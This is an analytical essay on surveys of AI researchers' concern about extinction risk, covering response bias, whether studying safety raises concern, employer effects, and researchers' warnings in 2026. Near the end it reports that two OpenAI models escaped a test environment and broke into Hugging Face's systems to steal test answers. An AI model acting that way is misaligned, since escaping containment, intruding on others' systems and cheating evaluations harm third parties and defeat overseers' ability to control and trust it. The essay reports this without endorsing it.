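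One person in the disempowerment category feared that humans would lose power as AI systems became more capable and more general. This is close to the permanent disempowerment that Grace and colleagues asked about in the same question as extinction. Adding all four categories to existential risk gives at most 12 percent, and probably less, because one answer could fall into several categories and some answers concern much smaller problems.

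A combined category of 12 percent would be larger than any single category in the London results. But other categories can be merged too, and nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Existential risk was a minority worry even on a generous count, but the figure of 3 percent partly reflects how finely the team divided the answers.

The format also doesn't record second choices. Someone who wrote "deepfakes" may have been almost as worried about extinction or may have thought the idea absurd, and both count the same. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary by the London team, answers "Our survey suggests not". That does not follow, because asking people for their greatest worry can't show how many also worry about extinction. The summary's description of the answers as a record of researchers'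 current perceptions, rather than as predictions, is better supported.

### What happens when most people don't reply

In both surveys, most of the invited researchers did not answer, which could skew the results. Suppose a team invites 10,000 researchers, 30 percent of whom are concerned about catastrophe. If 25 percent of the 3,000 concerned researchers answer and 12 percent of the other 7,000 do, the team gets 750 replies from the first group and 840 from the second. Concerned researchers then account for 47 percent of the 1,590 replies, although they are 30 percent of those invited. The response rate would be 16 percent, close to that of the 2023 survey.

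A survey can also understate concern. If 12 percent of the concerned researchers and 25 percent of the others reply, the concerned make up only 17 percent of the replies. Halving both of the original response rates still gives 47 percent, because the error depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates. A high overall response rate helps by limiting how far the two rates can differ. If 90 percent of all the researchers replied, the concerned could make up at most a third of the replies.

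These numbers are invented, and AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that worried researchers really were twice as likely to reply to the 2023 survey. The invitation was vague and mentioned only the future of AI progress. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left in protest partway through. Around 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Even if all of them would have put the risk at zero, the share of respondents who put it at 10 percent or more on the broadest extinction question would fall only from 47 to about 40 percent.

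AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers were probably keener to take part, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. To test whether such people produced the result, Grace looked only at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that the most worried respondents did not produce the 5 percent median. It is weaker evidence that they did not raise the mean or the share giving at least 10 percent, because respondents who had thought a lot about the subject had a median of 9 percent, and an excess of them would push both figures up.

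Some of the biases AI Impacts could measure had little effect or made the sample look less worried. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to reply. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for those from North America and Europe, so the sample would have looked slightly more worried if it had included them in proportion.

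Less is known about self-selection in the London survey. AI Impacts objects that the team reported no efforts to reduce or measure it and left out about a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves assume some self-selection, since people who want to answer such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field. But nobody has shown whether it made existential risk look more or less common as a top worry.

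### The organisers and their critics

People who run surveys can influence the results even if they report every answer honestly, because they choose the questions. Critics of AI Impacts' 2023 survey have focused on this. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the survey, and from other supporters of effective altruism. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers argued that these ties, together with the wording, had biased the survey towards alarm.

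Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them reflected the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. He also objected to having to assume that machines would one day surpass humans at every task, because not all researchers believe this and almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion under that assumption. He doubted, too, that most respondents were carefully analyzing the risks.

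The complaint about the assumption applies to the question that asked respondents to divide 100 percent between five outcomes. The three direct questions about extinction made no such assumption, yet they drew worried answers more often. The earlier question may still have led people to think about powerful AI before they reached the direct ones. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer, and the effects of wording support it.

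Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI ethics, which is a fair criticism of any claim that the results cover everyone who studies AI. Mitchell ignored her invitation and suspected that those who reply are more junior and get less email. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes.

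Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should establish whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. AI Impacts replies to concerns about funding that money for such work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please donors. It says much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would make little sense to pay for a better sample and then distort it. AI Impacts also reports that invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates. This is evidence about who takes part, but the critics mainly objected to the organisers' choice of questions.

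Surveys by other teams offer a partial check on the AI Impacts results. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which Zhang and colleagues asked 524 conference authors about the same five outcomes. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent, compared with 5 percent in all three surveys Grace led, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers by Michael and colleagues, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Serious concern among a large minority therefore does not depend on AI Impacts asking the questions, though the exact figure might.

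The London team also had a viewpoint. O'Donovan and colleagues write that AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of more immediate and unequally distributed ones, and they urge policymakers to work on risks of clear public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". They chose an open question, which allows for many kinds of worry but can't measure how likely anyone thinks extinction is. Their results show that most researchers are thinking about other things, not that extinction is unlikely, so the advice to policymakers needs a separate argument.

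O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they had special access to the future, and argue that asking for probabilities hides uncertainty and diversity. The first criticism is reasonable, although Grace and colleagues warn against treating the forecasts as reliable. The second is weaker, because the 2023 answers varied widely and 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. AI Impacts adds that policymakers have to guess about the future, since a decision to speed up or regulate a technology depends on a guess about its benefits and harms.

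### Other questions, other pictures

O'Donovan and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey of 475 AAAI members, 76 percent thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only one route to AGI, and someone could expect that route to fail but a new method to succeed, so the result is not by itself reassuring about catastrophic risk. In the London survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. This is compatible with the AAAI result because "inevitable" doesn't specify a date or method.

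The AAAI members also had to choose between designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits and pursuing AGI directly. Seventy-seven percent chose the first option. This result is hard to interpret because few people would endorse unacceptable risks, and a researcher could choose that option whether they feared extinction or biased hiring software.

Answers within the 2023 survey could support conflicting headlines. Grace and colleagues found that 70 percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but 55 percent thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Thirty-five percent said a slower pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27 percent chose the current pace and 38 percent a faster one.

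## Does studying AI safety raise concern, or do concerned people study it?

AI safety specialists are more worried about catastrophe than most other AI researchers. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. If so, safety specialists worry because of what they have learned, and other researchers would worry more if they learned it too. But the same gap would appear if people who were already worried chose to specialise in safety.

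### A survey of 111 experts

Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates the response rate at 10 percent. To qualify, they needed a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning job or one paper accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Most had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others were about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

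Respondents first rated their familiarity with eight concepts on a scale from 0 ("never heard of it") to 4 ("know it well"). Four concepts came from machine learning and four from AI safety. For each safety concept, a sizeable share of respondents had at most heard the name:

- the alignment problem (33 percent)
- scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people (58 percent)
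- instrumental convergence (63 percent)
- coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed (77 percent).

In the survey, 21 percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and another 16 percent knew a little about it. The abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.

Respondents then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from interviews Vael Gates conducted with AI researchers in 2022. Field used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 transcripts, and turned the top nine into statements. The table shows respondents' ratings before they read anything.

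| Statement | Agree (%) | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
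| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

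Safety researchers differed greatly from the other two groups on whether catastrophic risks are overstated and whether people can always turn AI off. The groups had similar views on whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. Industry staff disagreed most strongly with the idea that safety work wastes time.

Of the respondents, 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent thought the risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both seemingly contradictory statements. They may have meant that the risks deserve attention, but less than they get.

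### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field sees two worldviews behind these answers. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People who think future AIs will have no goals of their own also tend to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They tend to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop its own drives, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who hold this view are more likely to be safety researchers.

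Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build AGI. This pattern makes sense, because people who are confident they can switch a system off have less reason to delay building it.

It is less clear that experts fall into two camps. The evidence consists of correlations between answers to different statements, on a scale from −1 (the answers move in exactly opposite directions) through 0 (no consistent relation) to 1 (they move exactly together). Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, a fairly low threshold. Correlations of that strength would also appear if opinion ranged smoothly from relaxed to alarmed, with most people somewhere in the middle.

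### How much does unfamiliarity explain?

The averages for safety researchers probably come from about seven people, since each of the nine, rounded to two decimal places, equals a whole number divided by seven (1.57 is 11/7, for example). The industry averages fit a group of 14 and the academic averages a group of 55. These group sizes are inferred from the published figures. The published breakdown by career also suggests a small group of safety researchers, since its percentages fit a total of 86 people, eight of them safety researchers, better than they fit 111.

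In a group of seven, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" moves the average by 0.57. The gap between safety researchers and academics on whether catastrophic risks are overstated is three times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A bigger problem than the small sample is that most of these people came through one fellowship, which may attract or select people with a particular view of AI.

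The case that unfamiliarity causes scepticism rests on correlations between knowledge of safety concepts and opinions about risk. The more respondents knew about instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. This correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the concept would account for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers, though Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong. Some of the differences look more impressive as percentages. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But fewer than a quarter of respondents knew the concept that well, so the 15 percent is three or four people.

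The seven safety researchers in the sample of 76 could have produced most of the −0.23 correlation by themselves. Suppose that their familiarity with instrumental convergence averaged 2.2 points higher than everyone else's, that the standard deviation of familiarity (a measure of how widely answers spread) was 1.3 points across the sample, and that familiarity had no connection with concern within either group. Given the average levels of concern in the table, the correlation would still be about −0.21. These familiarity figures are invented, but they are plausible for people rating a basic idea in their own field. The correlation may therefore show only that safety researchers know their own vocabulary and are worried. Recalculating it for the academics alone would be a better test.

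Larger surveys give the idea mixed support. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers and found a correlation of 0.10 (standard error 0.086) between familiarity with AI safety and wanting it to have a higher priority. The true correlation could easily be zero, or as large as the one in Field's survey. About two-thirds of the researchers wanted AI safety to have more priority, so many must have supported it without knowing much about it.

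In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a higher median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment than those who had thought little. But when asked about five long-run outcomes, both groups gave a median of 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome. Those who had thought more gave higher medians to an extremely good outcome (15 percent against 10) and to one that was bad on balance (15 percent against 12).

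A sceptic could instead argue that safety researchers worry because they don't understand the technology well enough. Those in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. The sceptic's argument has the same weakness as Field's, because a difference in knowledge between two groups doesn't show that the knowledge changed anyone's mind. It also isn't obvious that knowing about Markov random fields helps anyone judge whether a future AI system would resist being switched off.

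A third factor might cause both familiarity and concern. Field cites a distinction by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt between an engineering approach to AI risk, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which reasons about very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments. Someone who trusts abstract arguments is more likely to read the safety literature and be convinced by it than someone who doesn't count such arguments as evidence. Expectations about AGI could have the same effect. Safety researchers were much more likely to believe that existing methods could produce AGI, and a person who thinks it is close has a reason both to study its dangers and to fear them.

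### What happens when people hear the arguments?

If unfamiliarity causes scepticism, explaining the arguments should reduce it. Field tested this by randomly assigning readings to survey participants. One group read an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, a co-author of a standard AI textbook, summarises the case for worrying about alignment. Others read Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning mainly about other technologies, or a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The comparison group read a *WIRED* article about a technique for blocking malicious uses of AI.

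Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but none of the readings had a clear effect on their opinions. With only about 22 people per reading, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Field suggests that people may defend their worldviews and find it hard to update their beliefs, which fits poorly with the claim that sceptics mainly lack information. Some respondents had specific objections. Two complained that the reading extrapolated from past trends, which they considered a poor guide to the future. A better grasp of safety terms would not settle that disagreement, because it is about evidence.

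Researchers had much more time to respond in the Gates interviews. Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, choosing 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two major machine-learning conferences. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety and 41 percent of AI alignment. Gates explained why an advanced system might pursue the wrong goals and why it might resist correction, and asked whether the arguments were sound.

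Researchers were split on both arguments. Some of those who disagreed thought that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch problems before release. Others pointed out that people have alignment problems too. The researchers who disagreed had heard the case from someone who knew it well and could still give reasons for rejecting it. However, when Gates followed up five to six months later, 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said they had done something new at work because of it. These results are self-reported and Gates had no comparison group, but they suggest that a long conversation can have more effect than a short reading.

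Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, measured opinions immediately before and after an hour of argument. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a short talk arguing that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. The 89 people who answered both times estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the median answer moved up one band, to 60–80 percent.

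Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This fits the idea that arguments raise concern among people new to them. But if study raises concern, the experts should have arrived more worried than the others, and familiarity had no clear relation to people's estimates before the event. The audience had chosen to come to a talk on extinction, so its least informed members were probably more worried than most people who know little about AI.

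Social pressure may also explain part of the shift. The audience answered the second survey just after hearing the speaker, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt they ought to give higher figures, although the poll was anonymous. There was no comparison group, and nobody knows whether the change lasted.

### Do pessimists become specialists?

The selection argument explains the gap without assuming that studying AI safety raises concern. Clancy (2024), a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, uses it in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* to argue that superforecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk deserve more trust than specialists'. Clancy focuses mainly on engineered pandemics, but the argument applies equally to AI.

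Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the chance that a natural event, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The third of participants most worried about AI put it at 0.14 percent, while the least worried third put it at 0.01 percent. Someone worried about AI might also worry about engineered viruses, because AI could help people design them, but AI has no bearing on asteroids. Clancy infers that some people are pessimistic about catastrophes in general.

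The remaining possibilities are that the specialists are too pessimistic or that the superforecasters are too optimistic. Clancy finds the first more likely. Undue pessimism about catastrophes gives people a reason to become specialists in them, but excessive optimism doesn't give people a reason to enter forecasting tournaments or help them win. Superforecasters who are too optimistic also find out when their forecasts fail, while specialists on catastrophe may never get such a correction.

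The asteroid finding has more than one possible interpretation. The people most worried about AI may handle small probabilities differently. Someone who rarely thinks in fractions of a percent will give higher answers to every question about rare events, however pessimistic they are. It is also unclear how much of the gap between the groups' estimates of AI risk the finding could explain. If general pessimism adds 0.13 percentage points to every estimate, it hardly matters for someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent, but if it multiplies every estimate by 14, it could explain nearly all of the gap. Asteroid impacts and giant eruptions leave a geological record, so researchers could check which group's estimates for these events are closer to the historical rate.

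Specialists can reply that they know of dangers that others have overlooked. Clancy accepts that they may have started with this advantage, but answers that the specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments before making their final forecasts. This weakens the specialists' reply, since an exchange of arguments can pass on a list of dangers, but it may not convey the judgement that comes from years of working on them.

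Selection could also have made the forecasters look calmer. A forecaster who became convinced that AI was likely to kill everyone might leave forecasting to work on AI safety, and would then count as a specialist. Machine-learning researchers who become alarmed may likewise move into safety work, leaving their calmer colleagues behind. These moves can widen the gap between two groups without changing anyone's opinion.

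### The comparison with philosophers of religion

In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 72.3 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, the belief that God exists, compared with 11.6 percent of other philosophers. A 2020 survey found a similar split. If specialist opinion always deserved extra weight, atheist philosophers would have a strong reason to reconsider. Critics of surveys of AI safety researchers have compared those researchers to philosophers of religion, because few people would cite the philosophers' views as evidence that God exists without mentioning who chooses that field.

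Skeptic Ink's *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8* quotes a blog post in which Adriano Mannino gave two possible explanations for theism among philosophers of religion. These philosophers may know the arguments better and find that they favour God, or religious people may be more likely to take up the subject. Mannino favoured the second explanation, citing research by the philosopher Helen De Cruz into how people enter the field and whether their beliefs change.

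*Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) analysed answers from 139 philosophers of religion, 61.1 percent of whom were theists. The most common reason they gave for specialising in the subject was their religious identity or a religious experience, mentioned by 36 percent, while 33 percent mentioned philosophical interest. Seventeen respondents had gone from religious belief to atheism or agnosticism, and 13 had gone the other way. Eleven of the 85 theists were former atheists or agnostics, whereas 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics were former believers.

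Religious belief clearly drew people into the field, and there is no sign that studying it made them more religious. The difference between 17 and 13 is too small to show that it made them less religious, either. De Cruz also relied on people's memories of their earlier beliefs, and the survey would have missed people who lost both their faith and their interest in the subject.

How far the comparison applies to AI depends on what draws people into safety work. De Cruz discusses "irrelevant factors", which influence a belief but have no bearing on whether it is true. A religious upbringing is the standard example, and a gloomy temperament would be another. A computer scientist, however, might change careers after finding the arguments about AI risk convincing. This would also be a selection effect, because the worry came before the job, but the worry would have come from considering the arguments,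 which is how people are supposed to form beliefs. Judging whether selection makes safety researchers less credible therefore requires knowing what made them worried as well as whether they were worried before they joined.

### Following people into the field

An alignment course that a Cambridge effective altruism group ran in 2022 provides some evidence about who enters AI safety. The organisers offered places to 342 of 450 applicants and estimated that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. By early 2024 they counted 123 working on it roughly full-time, an increase of 105. Of those 105 people, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and the organisers believed that most of them would not have joined without the course.

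At least in this group, most of the newcomers to AI safety had wanted to join before the course began. But the organisers were evaluating their own course, and they tracked careers rather than beliefs. Some people may also want to work on AI safety because of interesting problems or a growing job market, rather than because they think catastrophe is likely. And the organisers did not compare the participants with the 108 applicants they had turned down, many of whom may have entered the field without the course.

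Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks people's risk estimates from before they study AI safety until after they have chosen a career. An oversubscribed course that allocated places by lottery could run one fairly cheaply. Before the draw, the organisers would ask every applicant to estimate the probability of a clearly defined catastrophe by a fixed date. They would ask everyone again at the end of the course and two years later, including those who lost the lottery or dropped out.

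If studying AI safety raises concern, estimates of AI risk should rise more among applicants who win a place on the course than among those who don't. If concerned people choose to study it, those who later take safety jobs should have given higher estimates from the start, whether or not they won a place. Both could be true, and the study would measure the two effects in the same units. A question about asteroids would help to test Clancy's explanation, because if the course also raised estimates of asteroid risk, it would be changing people's general outlook or how they use numbers.

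Applicants to such a course are already interested in the subject, so the results might not apply to other AI researchers. A study could include those researchers by choosing people at random from conference authors, as Gates did, and paying some of them to study the safety literature. Another group could spend the same number of hours studying the best arguments against catastrophic risk. If each group's estimates moved towards the view it had read, the change would reflect the persuasiveness of the reading more than the risk from AI.

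## Does it matter who employs a researcher?

Most researchers work for an organisation with a stake in what people believe about their subject. A company that sells AI benefits when people trust its products, while a university department may depend on reviewers who dislike speculation. If employers influence how their staff judge risk, or attract people who already hold certain views, some of the disagreement about catastrophe comes from where people work. Social scientists looked for this effect among toxicologists and nuclear scientists long before anyone looked for it among AI researchers.

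### Toxic chemicals and nuclear waste

In 1992 Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic published a survey of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology. They asked whether evidence from an animal study that a chemical causes cancer makes it reasonably certain that the chemical causes cancer in humans. Among toxicologists in industry, 22 percent agreed, compared with 48.9 percent in universities and 52.7 percent in government. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter version of the study, calls this an "affiliation bias".

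The industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than their colleagues that animal tests predict effects on human health, and became less confident than the others only when a test pointed to cancer. Scientific doubts about a method would normally apply whatever the result, so this switch suggests that their employers' interests played a part.

Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the question in Canada in 1993 for *Intuitive Toxicology II*, and 150 of 490 toxicologists returned the survey. This time 42.1 percent of those in industry agreed, compared with 58.3 percent in universities and 56.4 percent in government. The three groups again had similar views of animal tests in general, which 68 to 72 percent of each group trusted. Each group had only 37 to 60 people, so the 16-point gap between industry and universities could be due to chance, but that is less likely because the same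 pattern appeared in two countries.

The cause of the gap is less clear. Canadian toxicologists of every kind trusted animal tests less when the result was cancer, so there may be scientific reasons for doubting such results. Those in industry had also worked more with human subjects and product testing, while academics had worked more with animals and had less experience assessing risk. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the effect of affiliation is reliable, but that they can't separate it from these other differences.

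*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear energy and waste. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories.

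Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues appear to describe the same sample in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (1991). They wrote to randomly chosen members of a national scientific association in Colorado and New Mexico, and more than 60 percent replied in each state, a far higher rate than in the large surveys of AI researchers. Of the scientists, 43 percent thought the permanent storage of nuclear waste posed slight or no risk, compared with 14 percent of the public and 8 percent of members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation.

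The scientists' views differed in ways that fit their employers' interests fairly well. Both states had large federal facilities that produced or used nuclear material, while state and local governments answered to nearby residents. Politics is a less likely explanation, because Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that ideology was an important predictor of perceived risk among state legislators but not among scientists. But a single survey can't show whether the scientists adopted their employers' outlook or chose employers who shared theirs.

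### The certainty trough

People with a stake in a technology often know more about it than others do, which makes the effect of an employer harder to isolate. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied the history of nuclear missile guidance, proposed a pattern that accounts for both stake and knowledge. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he calls it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and those who know nothing about it to fear it.

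In MacKenzie's account, the people who make a technology have doubts because they know about its awkward test results and unproven assumptions. People one step removed, such as managers and officials committed to the programme, see mainly the finished product and are the most confident. Outsiders who distrust the institutions behind the technology, or who prefer a rival one, have the most doubts. MacKenzie calls this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology dips in the middle.

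Real groups don't always divide clearly into makers and users of a technology. Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers and found the two hard to separate, because people at many sites contributed to each model. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting the models' shortcomings. Being close to a technology can therefore make people attached to it as well as better informed.

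In their London survey of AI researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", with the researchers closest to AI being more uncertain about it. Their evidence is thin, because they did not compare how certain people were at different distances from the technology, and the public, the most distant group, was the least enchanted. In a 2023 survey, 36 percent of the British public said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1 percent of the researchers. The public's doubts are compatible with MacKenzie's pattern, but they don't show that the people who make AI have more doubts than those one step removed.

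### Company researchers in the London survey

The London survey also directly compares researchers with different employers, although 77 percent of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But similar shares in every sector thought that most people do not understand those risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

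Answers about people's greatest worry differed only slightly:

- Hype was the greatest worry for 7 percent of researchers in firms and 4 percent of the others.
- Jobs were the greatest worry for 9 percent in firms and 7 percent elsewhere.
- Almost nobody in firms named AI's effects on the environment, compared with 2 percent in universities and research organisations.

O'Donovan and colleagues report differences between sectors for some worries, but not for existential risk. They had 51 categories of worry and divided the respondents in five ways, so if they tested every combination, about 13 differences would have passed their test of statistical significance by chance. The differences on hype and the environment are too clear for chance to be a likely explanation, but the two-point gap on jobs could be a fluke.

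These results only partly resemble those for toxicologists. Firms have a commercial reason to think the public worries too much, and researchers who see AI as overhyped may also think fears about it are overblown. But a simple bias in the employer's favour would not make people in firms worry more about jobs or hype. 43 percent of researchers in industry and 47 percent of academics said AI companies should need explicit permission to train models on other people's work. Employers therefore seem to have influenced these answers much less than those of the American toxicologists, where the gap was 27 points or more.

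The category "firms" covers every kind of company, from banks to small software businesses, and few of them train the most capable models. In Field's survey, which used a similarly broad category, industry staff were slightly more likely than academics to say catastrophic risks are overstated. Researchers at frontier companies could hold quite different views without changing either average much.

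### Frontier companies and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked about the automation of AI research and the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster until the process can run without people.

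Seven of the 25 people worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students and three professors. The other five came from nonprofits, a start-up and other large technology companies.

All seven frontier company researchers took the automation of AI research seriously and said their colleagues discussed it regularly. Most saw a fairly clear path to it through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth. The four former company researchers had mixed views of the path. This might be because people change their minds after leaving or because doubters are more likely to leave, but four people are too few to tell.

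Participants offered several explanations for the divide. Company researchers said they had watched progress first-hand and seen earlier objections fail. Some also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for frontier companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that these companies depend on investors and have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

Academics have incentives as well. One professor described a culture in which people who don't criticise an idea appear not to know enough. A doctoral student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at a frontier company said academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding, while company leaders encourage people to discuss it. If these accounts are accurate, people in universities may understate their concern and people in frontier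 companies may overstate theirs.

The interviews show how these explanations look to the researchers themselves, but they can't establish how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 (14 percent) agreed to take part. They found ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme in alignment research. Both main groups also had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one frontier company researcher expected gradual change.

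The divide was mainly about how fast AI will improve. Twenty of the 25 researchers considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. At least four of the nine academics must have agreed, since only five researchers did not.

Events have since supported the company researchers' views on what AI would soon be able to do. One doctoral student had doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas. About a year later, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" and that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. This doesn't settle whether progress will become explosive, or how dangerous that would be.

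MacKenzie's certainty trough only partly fits these researchers. As makers of the technology, they do seem to doubt that anyone can control it. But they are more confident than academics that it will become very powerful, while the certainty trough implies they should be less confident.

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatories. It warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

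The statement gives no probability of catastrophe and does not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

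Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years there and at OpenAI before it. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, rather than on safety. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon argued that researchers could see the dangers and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports a more specific charge, that Anthropic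 was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible company.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". For comparison, the median AI researcher in 2023 gave a 5 percent chance to a broader outcome over 100 years.

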